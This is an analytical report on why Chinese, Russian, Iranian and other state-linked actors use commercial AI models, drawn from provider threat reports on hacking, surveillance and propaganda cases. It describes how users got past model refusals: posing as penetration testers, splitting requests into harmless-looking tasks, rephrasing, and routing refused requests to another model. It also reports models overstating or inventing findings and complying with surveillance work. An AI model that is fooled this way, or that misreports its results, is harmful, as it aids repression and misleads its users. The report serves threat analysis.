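# Why capable state actors use commercial frontier models, and what access controls achieve

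## State actors, model services and the puzzle of their use

Commercial frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time, sold as a service by the companies that run them. The best known are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, all from American companies. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, yet people working for those governments have used it, and OpenAI has found similar users on ChatGPT. These users include hackers, police, propaganda staff and weapons engineers. Some of the states they work for, especially China, have strong models of their own and plenty of people who know how to run them. It is not obvious why anyone there would send sensitive work to an American company's computers, or how much that company and its government can do to stop it.

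### Who counts as a state-affiliated actor

A state-affiliated actor is a person or group working for a government or on its behalf. The term covers salaried intelligence officers, contractors, and freelancers with loose government ties. Nearly the whole range appears in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

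One of the best-equipped actors was an espionage group that Anthropic connects with Midnight Blizzard, a hacking team that Western governments say is part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group had its own malware for Windows computers and phones. A municipal cyber police unit in China could query a government surveillance database. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, wrote for channels that already had an audience. One weapons researcher had links to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences.

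Users further from the centre of government are younger and have looser ties to the state. Two operators in a Chinese espionage operation against roughly fifty organisations were undergraduates in Hunan province, and one of them was interviewing for a hacking job at a security company. In Russia, a small freelance team wrote software for a drone swarm, though eight of its nine accounts did only ordinary freelance work. The team claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic could not verify this. In Mali, a single consultant did the engineering for a national surveillance platform. Plenty of state-affiliated use is innocent. Anthropic searched thirty days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

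These users lack different resources. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement describes an influence effort with 300 operators in one province and Chinese AI models running on local machines. That organisation is large and has its own tools. By contrast, the probable contractor who tried to recruit informants close to Uyghur fighters in Syria spoke no Arabic, and one person with a Claude account did the work of a team of analysts, running what was probably a religious-affairs intelligence desk. China as a state has Arabic speakers, analysts and AI laboratories, but a contractor or local bureau may not have access to any of them.

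### How people reach a model, and what the provider sees

The simplest way to use a commercial model is through a chat subscription, where a person registers with an email address or phone number and types into a browser. Developers use the API, which lets their software send requests to a model running on the provider's computers. Agent tools such as Claude Code let the model carry out many steps by itself, running commands and reading the results. Large cloud companies also offer some of these models, in which case the customer's contract and account are with the cloud company.

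People whom the provider does not serve often go through a proxy reseller, which sells access through accounts held in other names. Chinese developers call these businesses "transfer stations". According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found them operating openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, selling Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* lists pooled free credits, resold quotas, subscriptions split among several users and accounts opened with stolen credit cards among the reasons for the discount. Some resellers also save money by secretly sending requests to a cheaper model than the one the customer selected.

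A provider can learn a considerable amount from all this traffic, but there are limits. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for tracing a harmful agent back to the account behind it. The paper assumes that the provider keeps the input and output of each call for a limited time, along with the call's time, session and account. The provider does not see the agent's actions in the outside world, the tools and machines around the model, or any rewriting that the operator did before sending the text.

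A user's messages alone can reveal who the user is. According to Anthropic, staff of three Iranian propaganda institutions reached Claude through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and registered with foreign phone numbers, but then repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversation. However, a provider's records don't always show who the user is or what they asked. A reseller's account identifies the reseller, and a stolen API key, the credential that a customer's software sends with each request, identifies its rightful owner. Some customers also buy under zero-data-retention terms, under which the provider keeps no copy of the exchange. A platform serving virologists at civilian and military institutes used such a service to hide what its users were asking.

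Anyone with suitable hardware can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it themselves, as Chinese law enforcement apparently does with DeepSeek and Qwen. The developer then receives no log and has no account to close. In Mali, the finished surveillance platform ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped the design work but left the platform running. Running a model locally requires hardware and labour to maintain it. Chocron and colleagues think most operators of capable agents, including malicious ones, prefer a hosted model because it spares them that burden and gives them immediate access to the strongest abilities.

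Open weights do not guarantee privacy, though. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI, so a provider again holds their account and can read their traffic. A Chinese police bureau can use a foreign service, a Chinese company's service, or a model on its own computers, and only the last option keeps anyone else from handling its data.

### Where access controls act

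An access control is any measure that decides who may use a model and for what. Governments and companies can apply one at five points:

- Chips: export rules limit who may buy the advanced processors that train and run large models.
- Cloud: rules limit who may rent those processors in somebody else's data centre.
- Account: regional bans, know-your-customer (KYC) checks of identity and account closures decide who may use a service.
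- Request: the model itself refuses, or a safeguard classifier (a separate system that reads requests and answers) blocks the exchange.
- Model release: the developer keeps a model or its weights back, or opens sensitive abilities only to vetted users through a trusted access programme.

The controls on chips and cloud are together called compute controls. Account and request controls do not apply to someone who runs downloaded weights on their own hardware, and a release decision comes too late for weights that are already public.

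Request controls do limit what users can get from the service itself. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence campaign in which the company's models refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying. ChatGPT also refused to help the user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report, and the campaign had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT. This is called displacement, when a blocked user shifts to another account, provider, model or method. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that some actors move to open-source models once safeguards create too much friction.

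### The puzzle

In November 2025, Anthropic attributed a hacking campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude (*Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The security blogger mbgsec (2025) wondered why Chinese attackers would use Claude Code. In *China's AI Revolution* (2025), a commentator who rates the Chinese models Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen among the world's best wrote, "A Chinese state sponsored hacking group isn't going to use Claude Code."

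Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A capable state has skilled staff and can run its own models.
2. A foreign service records what its users do and can cut them off.
3. So a capable state should avoid foreign services.
4. Yet the cases exist.

One way to resolve the puzzle is to deny that the cases are what they seem. *China's AI Revolution* does this, objecting that Anthropic gave no evidence that a Chinese group was behind the campaign. Anyone who accepts the cases has to find the error earlier in the argument, where there are three places it could be.

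People who point to a capability gap reject the first premise, at least in the form the argument needs. They grant that China can run its own models, but argue that if those models do the job noticeably worse, having them is no reason to avoid better ones.

According to the explanation from convenience, both premises can be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The inference assumes that whoever picks the tool is also the one harmed by exposure. A police analyst with a daily report to file saves hours by using whatever works now, and if a foreign company ends up reading the report, the state suffers most of the harm.

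Those who favour the deniability explanation dispute the second premise. They argue that a service's records identify an account, and an account in a stranger's name is weak evidence of a government's involvement. They add that a ban is not much of a threat, since by Anthropic's account the operator of the virology platform was back within days of one. A bolder version of the argument holds that a foreign service provides useful cover, because an intrusion carried out with a widely used tool leaves fewer clues to who was behind it than one carried out with custom software.

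The three are compatible. Different users may have different reasons, and one user may have different reasons for different tasks, because the choice is seldom all or nothing. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to refine phishing software meant to run on DeepSeek. The Chinese weapons researcher ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude and connected it to the same targeting software. Users like these had their own models and were using them, as the first half of the puzzle assumes. This rules out the simplest capability argument, that they had nothing else, but their own models may still have fallen short on particular tasks.

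### Whose choice was it?

"Why does China use Claude?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

One puzzle is why a state would approve of such use. The closest thing to official approval in Anthropic's cases is a manual that a local state security bureau in China produced with Claude, which includes a prompt telling the model to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. The manual shows that the bureau had made the practice routine. But the bureau is local, and the manual is not evidence that anyone in Beijing weighed the risk of letting an American company read the names of people under surveillance.

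It is easier to explain why an office or a contractor would use a commercial model than why a state would. Klein told Axios that individual government employees and contractors are automating work that used to take teams of analysts. Their motives need not be the state's. A contractor paid for a finished briefing has an incentive to produce it quickly, and the ministry receiving it may never learn which model wrote the draft.

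State actors may also use an American model without having chosen it. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance-camera data on a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally, believing that Kimi would do the analysis. DeepSeek also relayed some requests, selecting users who reached its models through coding tools such as Claude Code. These users included engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police and an IT operator handling data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence.

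Anthropic is the only source for this and competes with both companies. But the requests arrived on its own systems, so it is well placed to know what they contained. Its claims about what the customers believed rely more on inference. If the account is right, the Chinese users among those customers followed the advice in the puzzle's third step and avoided the foreign service, but their data reached it anyway. They would have had to run a model on their own machines to keep their data from leaving.

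Substitution also happens in the other direction. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking criminal group sold cheap "Claude" access that led to a different model. The virology platform's developers built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse, so they chose the model for any scientist who chose the platform. A state user's request in an American company's logs is therefore weak evidence that the user chose that company. A VPN set up to get around a regional block is better evidence, as is a manual with instructions written for Claude.

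## Cyber espionage cases: what the hackers handed to the model

Hacking groups have the longest public record of state use of commercial models, and they differ greatly in how much of their work they give to the models. Losing an account would hurt a group that had built a whole operation around an agent tool much more than a spy who used a chatbot to translate a technical paper. It helps to know what these groups used an American model for before asking why they chose it.

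Their uses fall into four levels:

| Level | What the model does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Answers questions, translates, summarises public material | Everything else |
| Engineer | Writes, repairs and tests code, such as malware or fake login pages | Use the code in an intrusion |
| Operator | Runs commands on the target's systems through an agent tool | Choose each target and direct the work |
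| Orchestrator | Splits a goal into tasks, gives them to other copies of the model and acts on the results | Set the goal and approve a few decisions |

Many groups work at more than one level. Anthropic arranges its cases on a similar scale and warns that a higher level doesn't mean a worse attack. In several of the most serious break-ins among its 2026 cases, a person directed every step.

The level doesn't measure uplift either, which is the difference AI makes to the speed, scale or depth of what an actor can do. A skilled group might hand over nearly everything and only save time, while a few questions might teach an unskilled group to do something it couldn't do before. To judge uplift, you need to know what the group could do without the model, and a provider sees that only indirectly.

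### Advice and code

The public record begins in February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI named five state-linked groups that had used OpenAI's models. Forest Blizzard, part of Russian military intelligence, researched satellite communication and radar imaging and asked for help with small scripts. North Korea's Emerald Sleet looked for experts on Asian defence policy and drafted text suited to phishing, which tricks people into giving up a password or opening malware. Iran's Crimson Sandstorm also wrote phishing text and asked how malware escapes detection. The two Chinese groups, Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon, researched companies and intelligence agencies, translated technical papers and debugged code.

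These tasks were mostly advice, with some light engineering. OpenAI judged that its models gave these users only limited, incremental help beyond what they could get from public tools without AI. That is plausible, because the groups had been breaking into governments for years. American prosecutors blame Forest Blizzard, for example, for stealing Democratic Party emails in 2016, years before chatbots could write usable scripts.

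Much state use is still routine. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that malicious users, like other users, most often want help with research and troubleshooting. But the engineering has become more ambitious. A group that Google calls UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a security expert and asked for help finding flaws in router software. North Korea's APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to work through published vulnerabilities and check whether the attack code for them worked. China's APT27 used Gemini to speed up development of a program that probably manages a network of relays, which hide where an attack comes from.

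In these cases, Gemini mostly increased the amount of work the hackers could do. APT45 didn't need a model to understand a published vulnerability, but Google thinks the arsenal of exploits it built with Gemini would have been impractical to manage without AI.

Google also saw hackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude Code that contains over 85,000 real vulnerability cases from WooYun, a Chinese platform that collected reports of security flaws between 2010 and 2016. The add-on gives the model examples to reason from, so it reads code more like an experienced specialist. People with expert knowledge may therefore have more reason to want a strong model, because they can get more out of it.

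Google's reports cover AI use of every kind, and some of their cases provide little evidence about commercial services. Russian-linked hackers attacking Ukrainian organisations had a model write useless filler code to disguise their malware. One of the programs contains 32 checks of the computer's daylight-saving status. Google could tell from such oddities that a model had written the code, but they don't show whether the hackers used an American service or a model on their own machines.

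### GTG-1002: a campaign run mostly by Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, a year and a half after the first disclosures, Anthropic detected a campaign in which a group had given most of the hacking to a model. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002. Some commentators doubt the campaign's attribution to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

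The operators had built a framework that connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools. Claude split each attack into small technical jobs, and other copies of Claude carried them out. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. An attack went roughly like this:

1. A person entered a target, and Claude mapped its systems.
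2. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested whether it would work.
3. A person read the findings and approved the break-in.
4. Inside the network, Claude collected passwords and other credentials and worked out what each one opened. A person approved their use to go further in.
5. Claude searched the data it could reach and sorted it by intelligence value, and a person decided what to take and keep.

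Claude could do this for several targets at once. It also kept written records of each stage, so one operator could take over from another or resume after a break. Anthropic found signs that the group then passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

The hackers spent little time on the work themselves. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while the hackers spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours to extract a database, while the hackers spent five to twenty minutes.

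Overall, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on its own. It bases this on the speed, number and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several operations per second, far too fast for a person. The figure measures activity, so it is a poor guide to how much each part mattered. Choosing a target and approving a break-in take only minutes, but an intelligence service would consider them more than a tenth of the job.

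Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up, reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every result, which must have used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

GTG-1002 was well funded and professionally run. It had people to choose targets, engineers to build the framework and apparently further teams to exploit the access. Its hacking tools were overwhelmingly open-source programs that any security tester can download, and its engineers worked mainly on connecting them. Claude supplied labour, and there is little sign that it also supplied techniques the group lacked. Anthropic compares what such a system can do to the work of entire teams of experienced hackers. A large intelligence service already employs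 teams like that, but with Claude the same staff could go after many more targets at once.

### GTG-20006: Russian spies automate their routine

The group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 gave the model less control than GTG-1002 did, and it has more known thefts. It is reportedly linked to Midnight Blizzard, the hackers whom the US government blames for the 2020 SolarWinds breach, in which they reached government networks through a software supplier's updates.

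GTG-20006 targeted more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The targets included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. The hackers were particularly interested in drones. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone vision system. They then spent several days taking the system apart, learning which suppliers it depended on and finding details of a product the company had not yet announced. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

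In this case, the hackers used Claude mainly to run commands on victims' systems, harvest credentials and move through networks, while a person made each targeting decision. Claude also organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, which would otherwise have taken a team of analysts.

The most unusual part of the operation was an engineering task: GTG-20006 automated the rebuilding of malware that had been detected. Defenders normally gain time by learning to recognise an attacker's malware. Once a security company has a signature for it (an identifying pattern in the program), its customers' computers can block it, and the attackers have to build something new. GTG-20006's agents monitored whether security products detected its tools. When a product detected one, the agents changed the program, rebuilt it and checked again, and they were designed to repeat this until no product detected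 it. They then put the new version on a server, ready for use.

Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back to defenders, whose signatures may now become outdated faster than they can write new ones. The worry is reasonable, but Anthropic itself says the attackers can do this "at least in theory", and it gives no figures for how long a rebuild took or how often one succeeded. The worry is also specific to signatures, since a defender who watches for suspicious behaviour, such as an account suddenly exporting its whole mailbox, doesn't need to recognise the program.

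The human operators chose the targets and otherwise intervened mainly to adjust the stored instructions that controlled each workflow. Scheduled programs ran without human involvement, renewing stolen access tokens, which keep a user logged in, and copying files from victims' cloud storage.

It's hard to say exactly what the group could have done without Claude. It had its own malware and a phishing platform that imitated government organisations, but it used AI to build and maintain parts of these tools. Midnight Blizzard's history is a better guide. If the link is right, the same hackers had no commercial model in 2020, when they ran one of the most successful espionage campaigns on record. They could already break into ministries, so Claude probably let them work faster and with fewer people.

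According to Anthropic, the hackers compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, hoping to reach travelling officials and drone manufacturers. Microsoft had described the same method in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft's description supports the claim that the attacks happened, but it does not show how much of the work Claude did.

### GTG-10007: students, zero-days and an uncertain client

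The operators of GTG-10007, the Chinese operation with two undergraduates, probably lived in Changsha. Both students were studying computing, and the one looking for a hacking job had already interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. The group used Claude to run a programme that looks too large for students, with five lines of work in parallel: break-ins, reconnaissance of foreign governments, research into security products, malware development and the collection of intelligence from public sources.

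Anthropic found that Claude orchestrated much of this work. A lead agent divided a job among many others, and the system saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions. The collection work needed even less human attention. Thirteen agents downloaded public material on a schedule, including American military contract postings and social media posts. Another program scored the material, summarised it in the style of intelligence reports and sent the results to a portal.

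The group used Claude to look for zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. Finding one usually takes a specialist, and states have paid well for them. Claude took apart the software of network devices, suggested where a flaw might lie and wrote code to exploit it. It then tested the code on a copy in the lab and revised it until it worked. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

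Some of these possible vulnerabilities may not be real, because a model that invents credentials can also invent flaws. But the group did find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and confirmed them in its own lab. It also built working attacks for several families of network and security devices, and tried to use them against government organisations' devices around the world.

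The uplift here was probably larger than for the Russian group. At least two of these people were students, and an internship or a computing course doesn't normally prepare someone to run a zero-day programme around the clock. However, Anthropic does not say how many others were involved or how experienced they were, so the students may have had expert colleagues.

It is much less clear that the group was working for a state. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, and parts of it look like work for a government. The group probed government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian agency, and collected material that matched the priorities of state intelligence. But its targets also included schools, shops and more than a dozen Chinese companies. When its members took over an intrusion themselves, the victim was always in China,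 which would be an unusual focus for a foreign intelligence service.

The hackers could have been contractors with a government client and a private sideline, employees of a security company, or freelancers building up a stock of exploits and reports in the hope of selling them to one. Anthropic names no agency that gave them orders. A government would want much of what the group produced, but the evidence does not show that any government asked for it. If none did, GTG-10007 is a case of ambitious young hackers using the best tool they could get, and it involves no decision by a state to use a commercial model.

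### What Google saw during 2026

Anthropic learns about these operations mostly from records of how Claude was used. Google's researchers have Gemini's records and also learn from Mandiant, a Google unit that companies call in after a break-in. Mandiant's work lets them study attacks from the victim's side, whichever model the hackers used.

In February 2026, Google reported that hackers were only beginning to show interest in building agent systems. This was five months after Anthropic had caught GTG-1002, so either that group was well ahead of its peers or the most advanced users were not on Gemini. By May, however, Google Threat Intelligence Group had described a suspected Chinese actor using two ready-made agent frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One framework kept a memory of what it learned about the target's systems and used it to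 choose its next tool. The other searched for vulnerabilities and checked that they were real. This is orchestrator work, but Google describes only scanning and testing, so its report isn't evidence that the hackers got in.

Another Google report, published in September, found that Chinese hackers were putting AI on the networks they had breached, which helped them stay hidden, according to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026). In a separate case, attackers took over a cloud resource and then used agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials, all in under six hours. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that attackers' operations have benefited from AI. SecurityBrief Asia reported that the research described the change as incremental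 rather than a sudden jump to full autonomy.

Two months later, Google announced what it believes is the first attack with no human involvement at any stage. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google's researchers named exploit_agent. The system compares widely used software before and after the maker releases a fix, works out what flaw the fix repairs, writes an attack and launches it at systems that may not have installed the fix yet. Unlike GTG-1002, it had no people approving each break-in.

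It is unclear whether this was a state operation. The victims appear to have been French media, entertainment and education websites. The link to Russian speakers rests on comments in the code, and many criminals also speak Russian. Google did not name a group or government.

The clearest state link in the November report is a group tied to China that was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. Otto gives no number of targets or victims, so the case is better evidence of intent and engineering effort than of results. Google also found two open-source attack frameworks, Cairn and PentAGI, used against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. Days earlier, Zorz (2026) had reported in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* that Chinese-speaking attackers using Cairn gained access or data at 10 of at least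 19 targets. That is a much higher success rate than that of GTG-1002, which succeeded against a handful of its thirty targets, although the two groups may have had very different targets. As with the Russian speakers, the attackers' language is only weak evidence that they worked for a government.

More zero-days are in use as well. Google counted 22 that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count covers every kind of attacker and method, so it doesn't show how much of the rise is due to AI. AI also produces many false results. On October 21, the makers of PHP, a language that many websites run on, fixed two flaws, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. GTG-1002's operators also had trouble with false findings from Claude.

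### Why the most autonomous users are often not states

Among Anthropic's 2026 cases, criminals and a lone activist gave the model more freedom than the Russian spies did. The activist, a French speaker using stolen API keys, targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14. Anthropic concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports a similar warning from Google.

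Spies may have good reason to limit automation. Google found that the new automated tools are faster but easier to detect. A criminal who can empty a database in an afternoon may not mind being noticed the next day, but a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for two years needs to stay hidden. This would explain why GTG-20006 kept people in charge of targeting and put so much of its automation into avoiding detection. It's only a guess, and the Changsha group's scheduled agents are partly an exception, though the group collected public material and had less to lose from being noticed.

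Autonomous operations don't have to rely on a single provider. Exploit_agent combined frontier models with models running on local machines, and anyone can download a framework such as PentAGI. When Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts, the group lost access to Claude but presumably kept the framework it had built around the model. If so, the ban's effect would depend on how well another model could replace Claude.

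## Surveillance, influence and weapons cases

Outside hacking, much of the state use that American AI companies disclosed in 2026 looks like ordinary office or engineering work. Police used a model to write their daily reports, a propagandist in Africa used it to draft employment contracts, and rocket engineers used it to work on their code. A single request of this kind may not look dangerous, and the user may get everything they want before anyone notices. Closing an account may stop a hacker in the middle of an intrusion, but it doesn't take back the reports that a model has already written for the police.

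### Chinese security offices and their daily reports

The municipal cyber police unit with access to a government surveillance database used Claude Code to automate a daily report on politically sensitive incidents. Its software collected material from websites, searched the database and sent the report to supervisors. Anthropic tracks the unit as part of GTG-14021, a group of three operations devoted to "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest and dissent. The group also monitored the account of Li Ying, the dissident whom ChatGPT refused to attack. Anthropic gives no confidence level for attributing the activity to the police, but the database access is fairly good evidence because an outsider would struggle to get it.

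In the second operation, the local state security bureau that wrote the manual on using AI produced daily briefings on overseas dissidents and human rights organisations, formatted according to government templates. It also asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for venue details for Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anthropic considers these requests the most serious misuse in the group because they resemble scouting a location before an operation, though it doesn't report that any operation followed.

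The manual explained this workflow to the rest of the bureau. Much of the workflow doesn't depend on Claude, because another model could scrape the same list of civil society websites and fill in the same templates. Banning the bureau's accounts therefore removes its access to Claude, but staff could still follow much of the manual with another model.

A police academy student ran the remaining operation. Claude at first declined to process a weekly stability-maintenance report, but when the student tried again with a different prompt, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". The measures included stopping people from filing petitions, summoning them for coercive questioning and monitoring their movements. In another of the three operations, Claude complied over many sessions without objecting.

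The religious-affairs desk, which Anthropic calls GTG-14020, also used templates. Its operator had Claude compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist organisations and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Each template had a place for the target's scandals and for "grab handles", a term Communist Party officials use for anything that gives them leverage over a person. The operator also collected floor plans of religious buildings.

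Anthropic believes the desk was aligned with the Chinese government. Its targets matched the priorities of the party bodies that manage religion, and one user said they were an information security officer for the state. Anthropic mentions no refusals in this case. It says a unit that once had many teams of analysts has shrunk to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. But in its detailed account, Anthropic describes only one operator doing a team's work, and doesn't explain how it knows the size of the earlier staff. The comparison may be an estimate of labour saved rather than a record of analysts who lost their jobs.

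Some of this work goes to contractors. In a case called GTG-14022, a user had Claude score 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day for political sensitivity and rewrite them in official language, so that "Taiwan government" became "Taiwan authorities". Anthropic has medium confidence that the user was a contractor with government clients. It banned two groups of accounts and was still mapping a wider connected network when it published the case.

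Jacob Klein told Axios that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. The Chinese cases support this. Chinese security agencies watched petitioners, Tibetans and Falun Gong long before they had language models, and the models mainly let them watch more people with the same staff.

### Recruiting informants in Syria

The user who looked for informants close to Uyghur fighters in Syria gave Claude a task closer to fieldwork. The fighters had joined the new Syrian army, in units that China considers terrorist. Software unconnected to Claude extracted conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned the conversations into profiles in Chinese, noting who was short of money, separated from family or disillusioned. The user also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang,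 the Uyghurs' home region in China.

After the user chose someone to approach, Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. It also played an Arabic-speaking consultant who checked whether the messages were convincing. The user offered payment for reports on the Uyghur units, but Anthropic doesn't report that anyone accepted.

Claude refused several requests, including help with covert interrogation and with creating large numbers of fake personas. But it helped the user plan a campaign that would use mass complaints and automated accounts against Uyghur journalists abroad.

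Anthropic describes the operation as aligned with the Chinese government and judges, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor rather than a state security officer. Relatives in Xinjiang are useful as leverage only to someone who can work with China's domestic security services, which supports the link to the government. The user also drafted bids to sell surveillance platforms to government offices, which is a contractor's job.

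This is one of the clearest cases of a model supplying a skill the user lacked, since someone who speaks no Arabic could not have held these conversations alone. The ban took away the user's access to Claude as a translator, but the system for collecting chats ran elsewhere, and the user presumably kept the profiles Claude had already made.

### Building surveillance systems in Iran and Mali

Two units in Iran used Claude to improve the software security staff use. Both connected their tools to Arman, a central case-management system. A person's file in Arman contains their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab marked "action". Anthropic tracks the units as GTG-34007 and has high confidence that they were associated with Iranian paramilitary domestic security entities. It found signs that the units took tasks from senior officials and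 vetted candidates for government posts.

One unit belonged to an organisation with seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces, which claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The unit gave Claude the source code for the Arman system and had it build a web interface. The unit also used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets, from which the unit selected 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor.

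The other unit, in Qom, built a browser extension that looked like a tool for checking prayer times but harvested the identities of social media users. According to Anthropic, the two units shared no staff or code, yet both asked Claude to fix the same problems with Arman. That looks more like employees struggling with bad government software than a central decision to adopt an American model, though both units could have received the same order.

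Claude refused when the Iranians openly asked for profiling or propaganda, but it helped with many of the surveillance tools. In a separate case, an Iranian malware developer had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, but had more success after dividing the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. Software requests are hard to judge because the harm often depends on details that the task doesn't reveal. For example, a page that displays records is ordinary web development, and Claude would have to know whose records they were and who would read them to see the harm.

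Anthropic banned all 16 accounts, which cut off the units' engineering help, but they kept what they had built with it. The browser extension was already in use, and Arman belongs to the Iranian security apparatus.

The consultant in Mali, who Anthropic believes was independent, built a platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. It covers all three national mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards. It also flags people who use encryption or VPNs.

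Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records. The consultant designed the platform to get around this requirement, and had the warrant check removed from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic mentions no refusals by Claude. Claude could again have treated much of the work as ordinary engineering, but the request to remove a warrant check from an intelligence system was a fairly clear warning.

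It made sense to design the platform with Claude but run it on local models. A capable model is most valuable during the design, which happens once. Writing dossiers is repetitive and involves the most sensitive data, so the agency's own machines suit it better. Since no dossier had to pass through Claude, only a ban early in the design could have made much difference.

### Propaganda and the people who manage it

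Propaganda organisations used models to supervise staff and satisfy superiors. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to run daily content for a local station, Radio Lengo Songo. The scripts and posts supported Russia and the Central African government and attacked France, while appearing to come from Central African journalists.

Anthropic concludes that this person was the local media coordinator for Politology, an influence organisation descended from the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. Russia's foreign intelligence service reportedly took over Politology in late 2023.

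The coordinator used Claude for personnel work. Claude wrote job descriptions, a three-strike dismissal procedure, and contracts that required loyalty to the president and to "Russia and its contingent". The coordinator also had Claude score employees' articles and recommend whom to keep. When Claude objected that the scores rewarded political loyalty, the coordinator gave the criterion a neutral name and kept using it.

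The coordinator wanted Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the coordinator then attributed the material to anonymous sources. Both episodes show that a refusal may do little to stop someone who can change the wording and keep the same aim.

Evidence from outside Anthropic's records also supports this case. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes invoices for both services that list the address of a flat in Madrid and are tied to Artur Tevosyan, a key Politology figure in the Central African Republic. The invoices came to light two months before Anthropic published its case. The two accounts are not fully independent, because Anthropic began its investigation after a tip from the same researchers, but the invoices are a different kind of evidence from chat logs.

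Anthropic's disclosure had some political effect. Executive Digest's *Oposição centro-africana pede investigação sobre operação russa com uso de IA* (2026) reports that a Central African opposition platform asked for an investigation. The ban affected only the account. Radio Lengo Songo was broadcasting long before Claude existed, and the invoices suggest that Politology had access to another American model.

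A second Russian operation used AI even more heavily for paperwork. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes Dark Clark, a group that targeted Latin America. The group mostly used ChatGPT to write reports on its work for unnamed superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). It used ChatGPT less for creating fake material.

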